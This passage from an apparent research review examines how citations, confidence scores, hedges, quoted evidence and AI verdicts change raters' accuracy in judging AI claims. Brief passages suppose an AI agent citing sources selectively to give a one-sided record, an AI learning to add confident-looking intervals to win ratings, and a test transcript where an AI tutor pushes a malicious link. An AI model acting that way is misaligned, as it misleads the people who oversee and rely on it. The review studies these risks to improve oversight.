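Participants chose whether to open a source, so some of the difference may be because more careful people were more likely to open one. When Theta was wrong, 63% of the answers people gave after opening a source were also wrong, even though they spent about twice as long on the question.

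These sources were also better than many that raters will see. Kim and colleagues asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, why a given answer was correct, even when it was wrong, and drew three sources at random from each set of results. All the sources were real and relevant, and they tended to be accurate, so a reader could often find the correct answer by opening them. The researchers warn that fake or useless sources might do harm by making a wrong answer look trustworthy.

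An explanation can also contain evidence of its own mistake. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Even when the explanation contradicted itself, people answered correctly only 30.3% of the time, compared with 16.7% when it did not. With only three such questions, differences between the questions may explain some of the gap.

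### Citations that open into excerpts

If few people open sources, an AI system could show them the relevant passages. *Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that does this for AI answers about scientific research. When a reader clicks on a sentence, the tool splits it into separate claims and shows how many excerpts from the cited papers support or contradict each one. The reader can read the excerpts, open the paper at the right place with a short AI-written explanation alongside, or see passages from the papers that an excerpt cites.

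Fifteen graduate and medical students used the tool for one claim and a chatbot loaded with the same papers for another. They had ten minutes for each claim, then rewrote it from memory to match the evidence. A PhD student who did not know which system they had used graded the rewritten claims. The average grade for overall quality was 4.00 with the tool's excerpts and 2.87 with the chatbot, and the average for factual correctness was 4.13 with the excerpts and 3.07 with the chatbot.

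People using the excerpt tool opened an excerpt in its original paper a median of 20 times, while chatbot users opened a median of two papers. One participant felt that scrolling through the chatbot's answers had "funneled me into agreement". Of the eight rewritten claims that included evidence on both sides, six came from people using the excerpts. Excerpt users also remembered more of the evidence, but the researchers had picked the memory questions from material in the excerpt tool, which gave those users an advantage.

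The study measured factual correctness, which is much closer to accuracy than trust is, but participants did not have to decide whether a claim was true. The study was small, with two claims and one grader. Nearly all participants had read more than 20 scientific papers, so they were not typical raters, although about half knew little about the topic. They used the whole tool at once, so the gain could have come from the excerpts, the sorting, the explanations or the links to further papers.

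The tool made mistakes that participants could see. Another PhD student checked all 113 excerpts from the cited papers. Based on the published percentages, the tool had marked 102 as supporting a claim and 11 as contradicting one. The checker agreed with all 11 contradictions but only 75 of the 102 marked as supporting. Nearly all of the other 27 were on the right subject but contained no specific evidence. A reader who compared the tool's totals would therefore have seen about nine supporting excerpts for every contradicting one, whereas the checker's figures give about seven.

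The tool was worse at identifying first-hand evidence. Of the supporting excerpts it marked as first-hand, only 36% contained original data or results, and another 40% were theory, synthesis or interpretation. The check also covered only passages the tool had found, so it did not measure how many contradicting passages the tool had missed. Readers have no way to notice such omissions, though they can recognize a weak excerpt by reading it.

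The excerpts came only from papers that the AI answer had cited or that those papers cited. Kambhamettu and colleagues point out that if the AI chose its sources unevenly, the excerpts will be uneven too. For example, the AI agent could cite three papers in which similar training methods worked and leave out five in which they failed. Every excerpt might then be accurate and correctly labelled, but the rater would still see a one-sided record. To prevent this, the tool would have to search papers chosen independently of the agent's citations.

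## Experiments with stated confidence and hedging

Unlike a citation, a confidence score gives the rater nothing to check. Some systems show confidence as a percentage, while others use hedging phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...".

### Three ways to estimate confidence

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. Developers can turn these probabilities into a confidence score. For a multiple-choice question, they compare the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. For a short answer, they can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and use the probability of "true" as the score.

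Token probabilities describe which words are likely to come next, not whether a statement is right. A model that is equally likely to write "fell by a quarter" or "fell by 25%" gives each wording a fairly low probability, even if both are correct.

Developers can also ask the same question several times and count how many answers agree in meaning, as Jain and colleagues' fact-checking assistant does. This reduces the problem of wording but takes more computation, and the answers can still share the same errors because they come from the same model.

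The easiest method is to ask the model to state its own confidence. But its answer is also generated text, and the confidence it states is often too high. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) cites research in which models' stated confidence averaged 94% whether their explanations were good or bad.

### Calibrated and overconfident scores

Suppose three AIs each make 100 claims, 50 easy and 50 hard. Each AI gets 40 of the easy claims and 20 of the hard ones right, for a total of 60. The AIs differ only in the confidence they state for each claim.

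| | Calibrated AI | Overconfident AI | AI with one score for everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the easy half (80% correct) | 80% | 95% | 60% |
| Confidence on the hard half (40% correct) | 40% | 75% | 60% |
| Calibration error | 0 points | 25 points | 0 points |
| AUC | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Correct judgements by a rater who accepts any claim above 50% | 70 | 60 | 60 |

The usual measure of calibration groups together claims with similar scores:

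calibration error = sum over groups of (group's share of all claims) × |average confidence − share correct|

For the overconfident AI, this is ½ × 15 + ½ × 35, or 25 points. As with the replication forecasts, AUC is how often a correct claim scores higher than an incorrect one, with ties counting as half.

The third AI is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help a rater choose between claims. The overconfident AI's scores separate correct claims from incorrect ones as well as the other calibrated AI's do, but a rater who takes them literally accepts every claim.

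Developers can correct overconfidence if they have enough questions with known answers. If answers scored 95% are right 80% of the time, and those scored 75% are right 40% of the time, developers can relabel the scores to match. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied corrections like this to GPT-4o on maths and medical questions. Correction reduced the average calibration error of one score, based on agreement among five answers, from 67 points to 5. The raw score was not a probability, so the 67-point error mainly shows how misleading it would be to display that score as one. A correction fitted to exam questions might also fail on research claims, and relabelling cannot help evaluators tell claims apart if an AI gives them all the same score.

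### Confidence in a whole answer, a step or a word

A single confidence score can hide that some parts of an answer are more reliable than others. The AI agent that tested a new training method could count the false answers correctly but be wrong about why the number fell. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested whether more detailed scores help.

In this experiment, 192 US adults answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that most people could not answer unaided. Nearly all the participants had a degree, and none worked in medicine. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o. Four of the eight answers were wrong. Before deciding, participants could open links in the answer or search Google.

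Four groups of 48 people saw the same answers with different displays. One group saw no confidence information. Another saw a bar with a single uncertainty percentage that the model had stated. A third saw a diagram connecting the main claim to arguments for and against it, each with its own stated percentage. The last saw individual words shaded red, with darker shading for words the model had given a lower probability.

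| Display | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | Overall accuracy | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No confidence information | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Each reasoning step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

Word shading raised overall agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. Agreement rose by about six percentage points whether the AI was right or wrong, so the shading seems to have made people more inclined to agree without making them more accurate. The evidence for this effect is modest (p ≤ .05, in an experiment with about a dozen outcomes). Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the shading reassured people. Some participants used it to decide what to check, while others found it distracting.

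The diagram of reasoning steps mainly reduced how often people checked the AI's answers. The estimated rate of opening links was 31.8% with the diagram and 55.7% without any confidence information, and the rate of searching the web was 24.7% compared with 34.2%. People who saw the diagram were no more likely to agree with the AI, and they were less confident in their own answers. The researchers think people treated the diagram as a form of checking. One participant did not verify an answer because the tool seemed "to summarize all key information".

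No display reliably changed accuracy. The drop in checking did not visibly hurt accuracy either, perhaps because these questions were so hard to check. One participant who reported searching carefully and feeling very confident got only half of them right.

Better scores might have produced different results, but the researchers left the scores uncorrected because users of current systems would see them that way. They also balanced the questions by whether the AI was right and by its level of uncertainty. If high and low uncertainty appeared equally often beside right and wrong answers, no display of uncertainty could have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

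It is also unclear how much the level of detail contributed to the difference in the groups' behavior, because the displays differed in other ways. The bar, the diagram and the red shading looked very different, and the shading came from token probabilities while the other two came from the model's own statements.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

Plain words worked better in an earlier experiment with a similar design. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight hard medical questions and let them use any source. Some participants had no AI, and the rest saw answers from a fictional AI that was right half the time. In one group, half of the AI's answers contained a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems...", and in another, half contained an impersonal one such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems...".

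Kim and colleagues found that people who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI less often and gave more correct answers than people who saw no hedges. The gain is surprising because the hedges were assigned at random. A hedge was no more likely on a wrong answer than on a right one, so an ideal user would have ignored it.

Scepticism alone can't explain the gain either. When half of an AI's yes-or-no answers are wrong, rejecting more right and wrong answers in equal numbers leaves accuracy unchanged. The extra rejections must have been mostly of wrong answers, and an exploratory analysis did find less over-reliance on those. The hedges probably made people check the answers or other sources more carefully, and some of them found the mistakes. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, a pilot by Sohn, Hong and Park with only six participants, fits this explanation.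 Participants opened the source for 70% of hedged answers and 30% of unhedged ones.

Impersonal hedges, such as "There is uncertainty", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. The difference between these and first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure", could also be due to chance, so this is not good evidence that first-person hedges work better.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedging reduced people's confidence and their acceptance of AI answers without making people's judgements more accurate. It also describes an experiment in which people sensibly accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, but their decisions were no better because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. Warning raters that an answer is uncertain therefore helps little if they have no better way to reach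 one themselves.

### The gap between the model's confidence and the reader's

Ordinary AI answers leave out much of the information in a model's token probabilities. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of this information readers miss. In the first experiment, 122 people read models' answers and explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

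Token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78. People who read the explanations did only slightly better than guessing, with an AUC of about 0.59 or 0.60. They also overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions. The researchers had chosen questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models made more mistakes than they would on a typical set.

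In a second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers prompted the models to begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied the length of the explanations. People adjusted their estimates to match these phrases. They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra text did not help them spot wrong answers. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the answer and the phrase, a difference that could be due to chance.

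Those phrases were unrelated to the model's actual confidence. Steyvers and colleagues therefore selected the cases where the two happened to match, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with a low probability. In these cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones than with ordinary explanations. Simple phrases can therefore convey useful information if developers tie them to an informative score.

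On the exam questions, however, people's own answers did not improve, even in the matched cases. Across the exam experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Someone who knows that B is probably wrong still doesn't know whether A, C or D is right. A rater who only has to accept or reject a claim has an easier task, because good grounds for doubt are enough to reject it.

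### What "very likely" means

Small changes in wording can greatly change how people respond. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people would rely on answers that began with different phrases.

| Opening phrase | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
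| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The published percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase. The gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could easily be chance, but the gap between "not sure" and "certain" is unlikely to be. People also relied fairly often (68%) on "I would answer it's", which states no doubt.

People may understand a phrase differently from how a model uses it. Duan and colleagues collected the probabilities that people attach to 115 phrases, with an average of 336 ratings each. They then looked at which phrases GPT-4o used in its right and wrong answers to science questions, and fitted to each phrase the value that best predicted whether the answer was correct.

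| Phrase | People's reading | Value fitted to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| "absolutely certain" | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| "almost certain" | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| "very likely" | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| "I think" | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| "likely" | 0.66 | 0.00 |

The fitted values for GPT-4o's confidence phrases run from exactly 0 to exactly 1, which suggests that the researchers stretched them to fill the scale. The values probably show the order of the phrases better than the actual success rates, so the 0.36 for "very likely" doesn't mean that GPT-4o was right only 36% of the time when it used that phrase. Values for rare phrases may also be unreliable. The order is odd by human standards too, with "I think" well above "very likely".

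Taking the models' confidence phrases at face value often still helped somewhat in spotting wrong answers. But on a set of school maths problems, GPT-4o's phrases did worse than guessing, with an AUC of 0.41. Refitting the phrases to the model's record of right and wrong answers raised the AUC to about 0.6. A developer could do the same and show raters the corrected number instead of the model's phrase.

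Models may be getting better at choosing these phrases. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues gave nine models sets of simulated forecasts, such as the chance of a flood, and had them pick a description from a list running from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". GPT-5.4, the strongest model tested, was on average 8 percentage points away from published expert meanings of the phrases. Seven of the other eight models were off by 24 to 41 points.

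All nine models were much worse at describing how precise a forecast was than how likely the event was. A 70% estimate is more dependable when the individual forecasts behind it cluster tightly than when they are scattered, but the models mostly chose "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain" in either case. On a score where 1 is best, GPT-5.4 got 0.96 for describing likelihood and 0.37 for describing precision, although a different measure of precision raised the second figure to 0.57. Giving the models the summary statistics directly made no difference, so they seem to have trouble choosing the words.

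This experiment tested whether models can put a known number into words. A model could do that perfectly and still be overconfident about its own answers.

### Advice with an interval

Admitting uncertainty can also make advice more persuasive. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied...* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) reports 12 studies with 17,615 people. Most studies asked for predictions about sports games, and the rest about COVID-19 deaths or other people's preferences. Participants made a prediction and then saw one from a statistical model or a human adviser. Some saw only a best guess, such as 45 total points in an American football game. Others also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60.

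In most of the studies, people chose which prediction to submit for a cash bonus. In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the advice more often, or moved further towards it, when it included an interval, although the difference was not always statistically significant. The effect did not depend on the interval's width or on whether people had information about the adviser's past performance.

The effect was also no smaller for poor advice than for good advice, so an interval could make a rater more likely to accept a bad estimate. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that an adviser who admits uncertainty may seem more credible, and that people may give up their own guess when it falls outside the interval. Giving up the guess would be sensible if the interval were well calibrated, but an overconfident AI would give narrow intervals that exclude many reasonable guesses.

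Intervals and hedges may have opposite effects because "I'm not sure" suggests that the adviser may not know the answer, while "a 75% chance of between 30 and 60" suggests a careful calculation. An AI that learns from ratings could therefore learn to add intervals to its estimates whether or not they are accurate.

### Telling raters how reliable the system is

A developer who has no trustworthy score for each answer can still tell raters how often the system is right overall. Recchia and colleagues told their participants that the AI was correct most, but not all, of the time. In the experiment with 192 people, the average probability participants gave to the AI's initial answer rose from 53% to 81% after they talked to it. Measured in log-odds, they moved about half as far towards wrong answers as towards right ones.

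One remedy was to have half the participants first read the AI's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the AI was wrong, but did not reliably improve their accuracy overall.

Recchia and colleagues then gave 106 paid freelancers much more time. Each person answered 48 questions, with about 20 minutes to research each one online without other AI tools. Their accuracy was still only 73% or 74%, depending on the group, while the AI's answers were right 75% of the time. The AI's suggestions about what to look up did not help. After their research, people became more confident in the AI's answers, even the wrong ones. Checking can therefore reinforce a mistake when people start out expecting the AI to be right. But everyone was told the same thing about the AI's reliability, so we can't tell from these experiments how much that statement contributed.

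People can also underuse a reliability figure. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that the AI had been about 76% accurate in the past. They got 37.0% of the questions right alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answers. If the AI was equally accurate on these questions, they would have done far better by copying its answers. The published statistics imply that only about 27 people took part.

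*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin in which an AI's stated confidence influenced whether people believed it was correct, but the accuracy they observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted its answers. Raters of technical claims rarely get to observe an AI's accuracy, because nobody tells them afterwards which claims were right.

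### Using confidence to decide what to check

Confidence scores are most useful when they direct a rater's attention to the claims most likely to be wrong. Suppose a rater has time to check 20 of the overconfident AI's 100 claims, each check shows whether the claim is true, and the rater accepts the other 80.

| Which claims the rater checks | Errors found, on average | Final correct judgements |
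|---|---|---|
| 20 from the hard half, scored 75% | 12 | 72 |
| 20 at random | 8 | 68 |
| None, because every score is above 70% | 0 | 60 |

The scores are badly calibrated in all three cases. They help a rater who uses them to rank the claims, but they do harm when the rater stops checking because a score is high. Confidence displays can encourage either response. One of Villavicencio and colleagues' participants reported that, at around 50%, "I had to really dig", while others trusted the display and checked nothing. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* also found that people were more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high, and that explaining the AI's uncertainty did not change their confidence.

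In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a tool that picks out the most doubtful parts of a long AI answer, explains the doubt and suggests what the reader could do about it. They compared it with ordinary confidence cues in an experiment with 18 people who had limited time or effort for checking. With the tool, people checked more efficiently, directed their effort better and found the work less demanding. The sample was small, and the tool combined several kinds of help, so it is unclear which ones mattered.

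A rater who ranks claims by score and always starts with the lowest may never reach the 10 wrong claims that the overconfident AI scored at 95%. To find some of them, the rater would also need to check a few randomly chosen high-scoring claims. Enough of these checks would also show that claims scored at 95% are correct only 80% of the time, but an expert might have to do the checking when the claims are technical.

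## Experiments comparing evidence, explanations and verdicts

An AI fact-check has several parts, including a confidence score. To find out which parts make raters more accurate, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed different combinations to separate groups of raters.

### One fact-check shown in ten ways

The claims were sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. In a typical example, a user asks why some lakes are green, and the rater judges a sentence about phosphorus and nitrogen: "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and their majority verdict served as the right answer.

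The AI fact-checker was right about 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual raters working alone. Its accuracy was only 60.5% on the 280 sentences for which its confidence was 62% or lower. The researchers concentrated on these 280 because people can help most where the AI is weak.

Each group had about 72 people, and nobody took part in more than one. Everyone could also search the web.

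- One group had no help from the AI.
- One saw the AI's search queries and results, with a snippet from each page.
- One saw the search results and quoted evidence, a numbered list of the passages that the AI had selected as most relevant.
- Six saw other combinations. One of these groups saw only the verdict, one saw the verdict and a confidence score, one saw evidence, reasoning and verdict, and one saw all of these with the confidence score. The remaining two saw no verdict.
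- One saw two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts.

A program checked that the quotations matched the web pages word for word, and raters saw a warning that the AI's information could mislead them.

Quotations can help raters notice disagreements between sources that the AI's reasoning and verdict leave out. In one sample output, the AI reasons that adults need 40 mg of vitamin C a day and that 100 g of strawberries contain 58.8 mg, so it rates the claim that strawberries supply a significant share of the daily need as accurate, with 95% confidence. But one of the passages it quotes gives a usual range of 5 to 50 mg per 100 g. At the bottom of that range, 100 g would supply only an eighth of the daily need.

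### Accuracy when the AI was right and when it was wrong

The table shows the most informative comparison. The last column measures how well raters distinguished cases the AI judged correctly from cases it judged incorrectly, whether or not they saw its verdicts.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Accuracy on all 280 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
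| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% | 0.85 |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% | 1.18 |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% | 0.95 |

The 45% is not a published figure, but it follows from the other numbers in its row and the AI's accuracy of 60.5%.

The paper gives two figures for raters without help. A caption puts their accuracy at 69.3%, but the accuracy formula gives a lower number:

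0.605 × 71.3% + 0.395 × 61.5% = 67.4%

The appendix gives 67.3%, which fits. Quoted evidence therefore seems to have raised accuracy by about 6 percentage points, not 4.

With quoted evidence, raters were 8 points more accurate when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they were 2.5 points more accurate, a rise that could be due to chance. With the AI's reasoning and verdict added, accuracy was about 15 points higher than with no help when the AI was right, but about 16 points lower when it was wrong. The reasoning and verdict mostly made raters agree with the AI more, while the evidence alone made them better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

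The harm from wrong verdicts is better established than the benefit of evidence. The drop in accuracy with reasoning and a wrong verdict would be very unlikely by chance alone (p < .001), and it appeared again when the researchers offered other raters a bonus for accuracy. The overall gain from evidence (p = .023) was one of nine comparisons with the unaided group. If none of the nine displays had any effect, the chance of at least one p-value that low would be roughly 19%. Overall, raters who saw only evidence were not reliably more accurate than those who also saw reasoning and a verdict.

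Search results without selected quotations made almost no difference (68.7%), although raters spent the most time on them. Raters who saw two opposing outputs did worst, at 64.9%, but that too could be due to chance. They had twice as much text to read as any other group, and Jain and colleagues suspect that many ignored it.

When the AI was wrong, raters who saw its verdict with a confidence score were less accurate than unaided raters (p = .042). Raters who saw the verdict alone were also less accurate, but not significantly so. The two effects are too similar to show that either display is safer.

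If people reacted the same way to other claims, raters would do better with the AI's reasoning and verdict than with quoted evidence once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. At the AI's accuracy on the full set, 87.7%, they would score about 81% with the reasoning and verdict and 77% with the evidence. The researchers found that raters did better with some other displays than with evidence on claims the AI was more confident about. A company that compared displays by average accuracy on all its claims could easily choose the one that leaves raters worst at catching mistakes. It would also gain little from showing raters the verdict, since copying the AI would score 87.7%.

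### What changed with practice

Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of raters, who by then had more fact-checking experience. Each of four groups had about 470 participants. Without help, raters correctly judged 74.1% of the 280 difficult sentences, up from 67.3%. Quoted evidence no longer made a reliable difference to accuracy. The full output, with reasoning, verdict and confidence score, lowered accuracy to 70.0% (p = .004).

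One plausible reason is that practised raters can find good evidence themselves, so the AI's quotations add little, while a wrong verdict can still mislead them. But the experiment did not follow individual raters over time. The better raters may have been more likely to keep taking part, which would explain part of the change.

Practice may also explain much of the 2-point gain in accuracy from showing raters evidence when their ratings were combined with the AI's. The researchers used the AI's rating when its confidence was above 62% and the majority vote of several raters otherwise. This gave 89.3% accuracy with unaided raters and 91.3% with raters who saw quoted evidence, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. However, the ratings with evidence came from a later round, which people from earlier rounds could join. When the researchers collected both kinds of rating at the same time from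 practised raters, accuracy was 90.3% without evidence and 90.5% with it. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, which may make all the combined figures slightly too high.

Some raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. Among raters offered this bonus, those without help scored 68.9% and those who saw quoted evidence scored 72.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Raters offered the bonus still did much worse when they saw reasoning and a wrong verdict than when they had no help, so carelessness alone is unlikely to explain why people follow wrong verdicts.

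A company that employs the same people for months should probably give more weight to the results from practised raters. For such a team, these experiments give good reason to hide the full output but little reason to expect quoted evidence to help.

### Passages, explanations or both

An earlier experiment found a similar pattern with a different AI and different claims. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each. The claims, half of them false, came from a game in which players use Wikipedia to write claims meant to fool other players. The participants were split into five groups of 16. The first group saw only the claims. The second also saw ten Wikipedia passages, the third saw a ChatGPT verdict and explanation based on those passages, and the fourth saw both the passages and ChatGPT's response. The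 fifth saw two ChatGPT explanations that argued for opposite verdicts.

| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 0.25 |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 0.91 |
| Explanation with verdict | 87% | 35% | 0.74 |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.95 |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% | 0.76 |

Here "right" and "wrong" always refer to the verdict in ChatGPT's single explanation, even for groups that did not see it.

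Overall, people scored 59% with only the claim, 73% with passages and 74% with an explanation. People with explanations made a much larger share of their mistakes when ChatGPT was wrong than people with passages did. All four kinds of help improved discrimination (d′), but the differences between them are too small to rank with so few people per group. Response bias differed more clearly, since people who saw the single explanation agreed with ChatGPT much more often.

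ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78% of the time, so people with passages or explanations would have done better on average by copying them. Raters in the Google DeepMind experiment had a better chance of outperforming the AI because the researchers had picked sentences it was weak on.

People took about 1.0 minute per claim with an explanation, compared with 2.5 minutes with passages, which totaled nearly 1,900 words per claim. Those who had both took 2.7 minutes, so they probably read the passages, yet they were right only 43% of the time when the explanation was wrong. That score is between those for passages alone and an explanation alone, which is consistent with people reading the evidence but still being influenced by the explanation. The groups were too small to be sure.

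People who saw only an explanation and correctly rejected it most often noticed that it contradicted itself (41% of such cases). For example, ChatGPT labeled as false a claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but its explanation gave a Massachusetts town as the place of death and a New York cemetery as the burial place. The explanations came from GPT-3.5, a 2023 model. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, which would leave raters with fewer such clues.

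Showing people explanations for both sides made them less dependent on one verdict, but it also gave them a well-written case for the wrong answer. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for games won. When asked to support the claim, ChatGPT repeated the false ranking as though it came from Wikipedia. The opposing explanation correctly gave his rank as fifth. Someone without the passages could only guess which explanation was accurate.

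### Evidence inside the task

Quoted evidence can help only people who read it. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with linked sources, people opened a source in about a quarter of the cases where they could. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) instead put two evidence documents inside the task, and participants could click to reveal the text. Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for all eight claims, and only three never opened any.

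Easier access is a likely reason for the difference, but the experiments differed in other ways too. There were only two documents per claim, and the AI's explanations referred to them directly. People also seem to have read the explanations in place of some of the documents. Among people who saw only the AI's verdict and certainty percentage, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that also had written explanations.

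For each claim, participants chose whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research. They used the prediction 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong, so they distinguished correct predictions from incorrect ones fairly well (d′ of about 1). The explanations made no reliable difference. Every group could read the evidence, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the evidence contributed. Participants also saw how certain the AI was, and the eight claims may have been unusually easy or hard.

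Choosing between using a prediction and doing more research also differs from judging whether a claim is true. Warren and colleagues first asked for a true-or-false judgement, but in early trials people concentrated on the evidence and paid little attention to the AI's verdict and explanation. The researchers therefore changed the question and added a five-minute limit, which made the experiment better at measuring reliance on the AI. A company that wants independent ratings, though, would want raters to concentrate on the evidence as people did in the early trials.

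The documents did not name their sources, although the instructions told participants to treat them as reasonably reliable. Some participants tried to judge a document's credibility by its format, language and, most often, statistics. One usually sided with the AI "if the evidence had actual numbers and data from respectable sources". Since participants could not see who the sources were, the numbers must have made them seem respectable.

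These comments point to a risk in judging technical claims, because an AI agent's exact counts of false answers might convince a rater who never asks how the agent chose its questions. However, the comments do not show that statistics led people to wrong answers.

### Showing the two most likely answers

An AI can also show that it is unsure by offering more than one answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, researchers had OpenAI's small model GPT-5-mini give its two most likely answers to each question, with a short explanation of each. On the 122 questions where the model had low confidence, people scored 28.4% without help and 38.3% with the two answers. The model alone scored 37.7%, so people with the two answers did only about as well as they would have by copying the model's preferred answer.

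The improvement came mainly from questions the model got right, where people's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. Their accuracy did not reliably improve on questions the model got wrong. People adopted an AI suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, so seeing an alternative did not make them very selective.

The researchers also noticed that people tended to favour the first suggestion over the second, even when the second was correct. They interpret this as anchoring, but the evidence comes from a handful of questions. The first suggestion was also more likely to be correct, so preferring it could be reasonable. Showing half of the participants the same two answers in the opposite order would separate these explanations.

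In another version of the experiment, the AI divided each question into smaller ones, asked people about those it was unsure of, and combined the results into a final answer. This method scored 26.3%, no better than people alone. It failed completely on transcripts in which people had to judge whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. In one transcript, a supposed tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The AI produced ten questions, all about gardening rather than the tutor's behaviour.

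A checklist for a research claim could fail in the same way. It might lead a rater to confirm that the agent counted false answers correctly in both tests, but not to check whether those tests represent ordinary use.

### Answering before seeing the verdict

If verdicts do harm by anchoring raters, raters should accept fewer wrong ones when they make their own judgement first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) included this condition in an experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI named the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions.

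Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think: answering first with the option to revise afterward, waiting 30 seconds for the suggestion, or clicking a button to see it.

| How people saw the AI's suggestion | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Right ingredient on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
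| Immediately | 8% | 56% |
| With a design meant to make them think | 27% | 57% |

The designs greatly reduced the harm from wrong suggestions but did not raise overall accuracy. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people were about 72% accurate with immediate suggestions and 67% accurate with the other designs. If the AI had been right only half the time and people had reacted the same way, the designs would have raised overall accuracy from about 40% to 47%. Even so, people who never saw the AI did much better on the questions it got wrong.

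This is only weak evidence of anchoring, because Buçinca and colleagues found no reliable difference between the three designs, and two of them, waiting and clicking a button, do not require a person to commit to an answer. All three may have worked by giving people time to think, or by making them less willing to rely on the AI. People's opinions were again a poor guide to how well they did, since those who trusted or liked the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong.

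*Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports a more direct test, which changed only the order in which people saw a number and background information before estimating a quantity. Their estimates ended up about half of the way from the number to the truth when the number came first, and about two-thirds of the way when it came after the background. The number therefore influenced estimates more when it came first, which suggests that raters should see evidence before a verdict. However, the experiment used numbers instead of verdicts, and the exact figures need caution because the reported effect size of 0.52 does not match the reported averages, which imply about 0.8.

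People who give their own answer first still move a long way towards advice. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people made a forecast, saw a recommendation and then gave a final forecast. They gave a weight of 0.65 to one AI's recommendation and 0.55 to another's, so their final forecasts were closer to the advice than to their first forecasts. They also gave a human expert's advice a weight of 0.55, so they were not uniquely deferential to AI. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathology experts gave an AI's estimate more weight when they were under time pressure, as paid raters often are.

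People who were confident in their first answer changed it less often. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, the odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer fell by about 42% for each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale, after controlling for whether the person and the AI were right. This helps if confident people tend to be right, but it would also make people less likely to correct a confident mistake.

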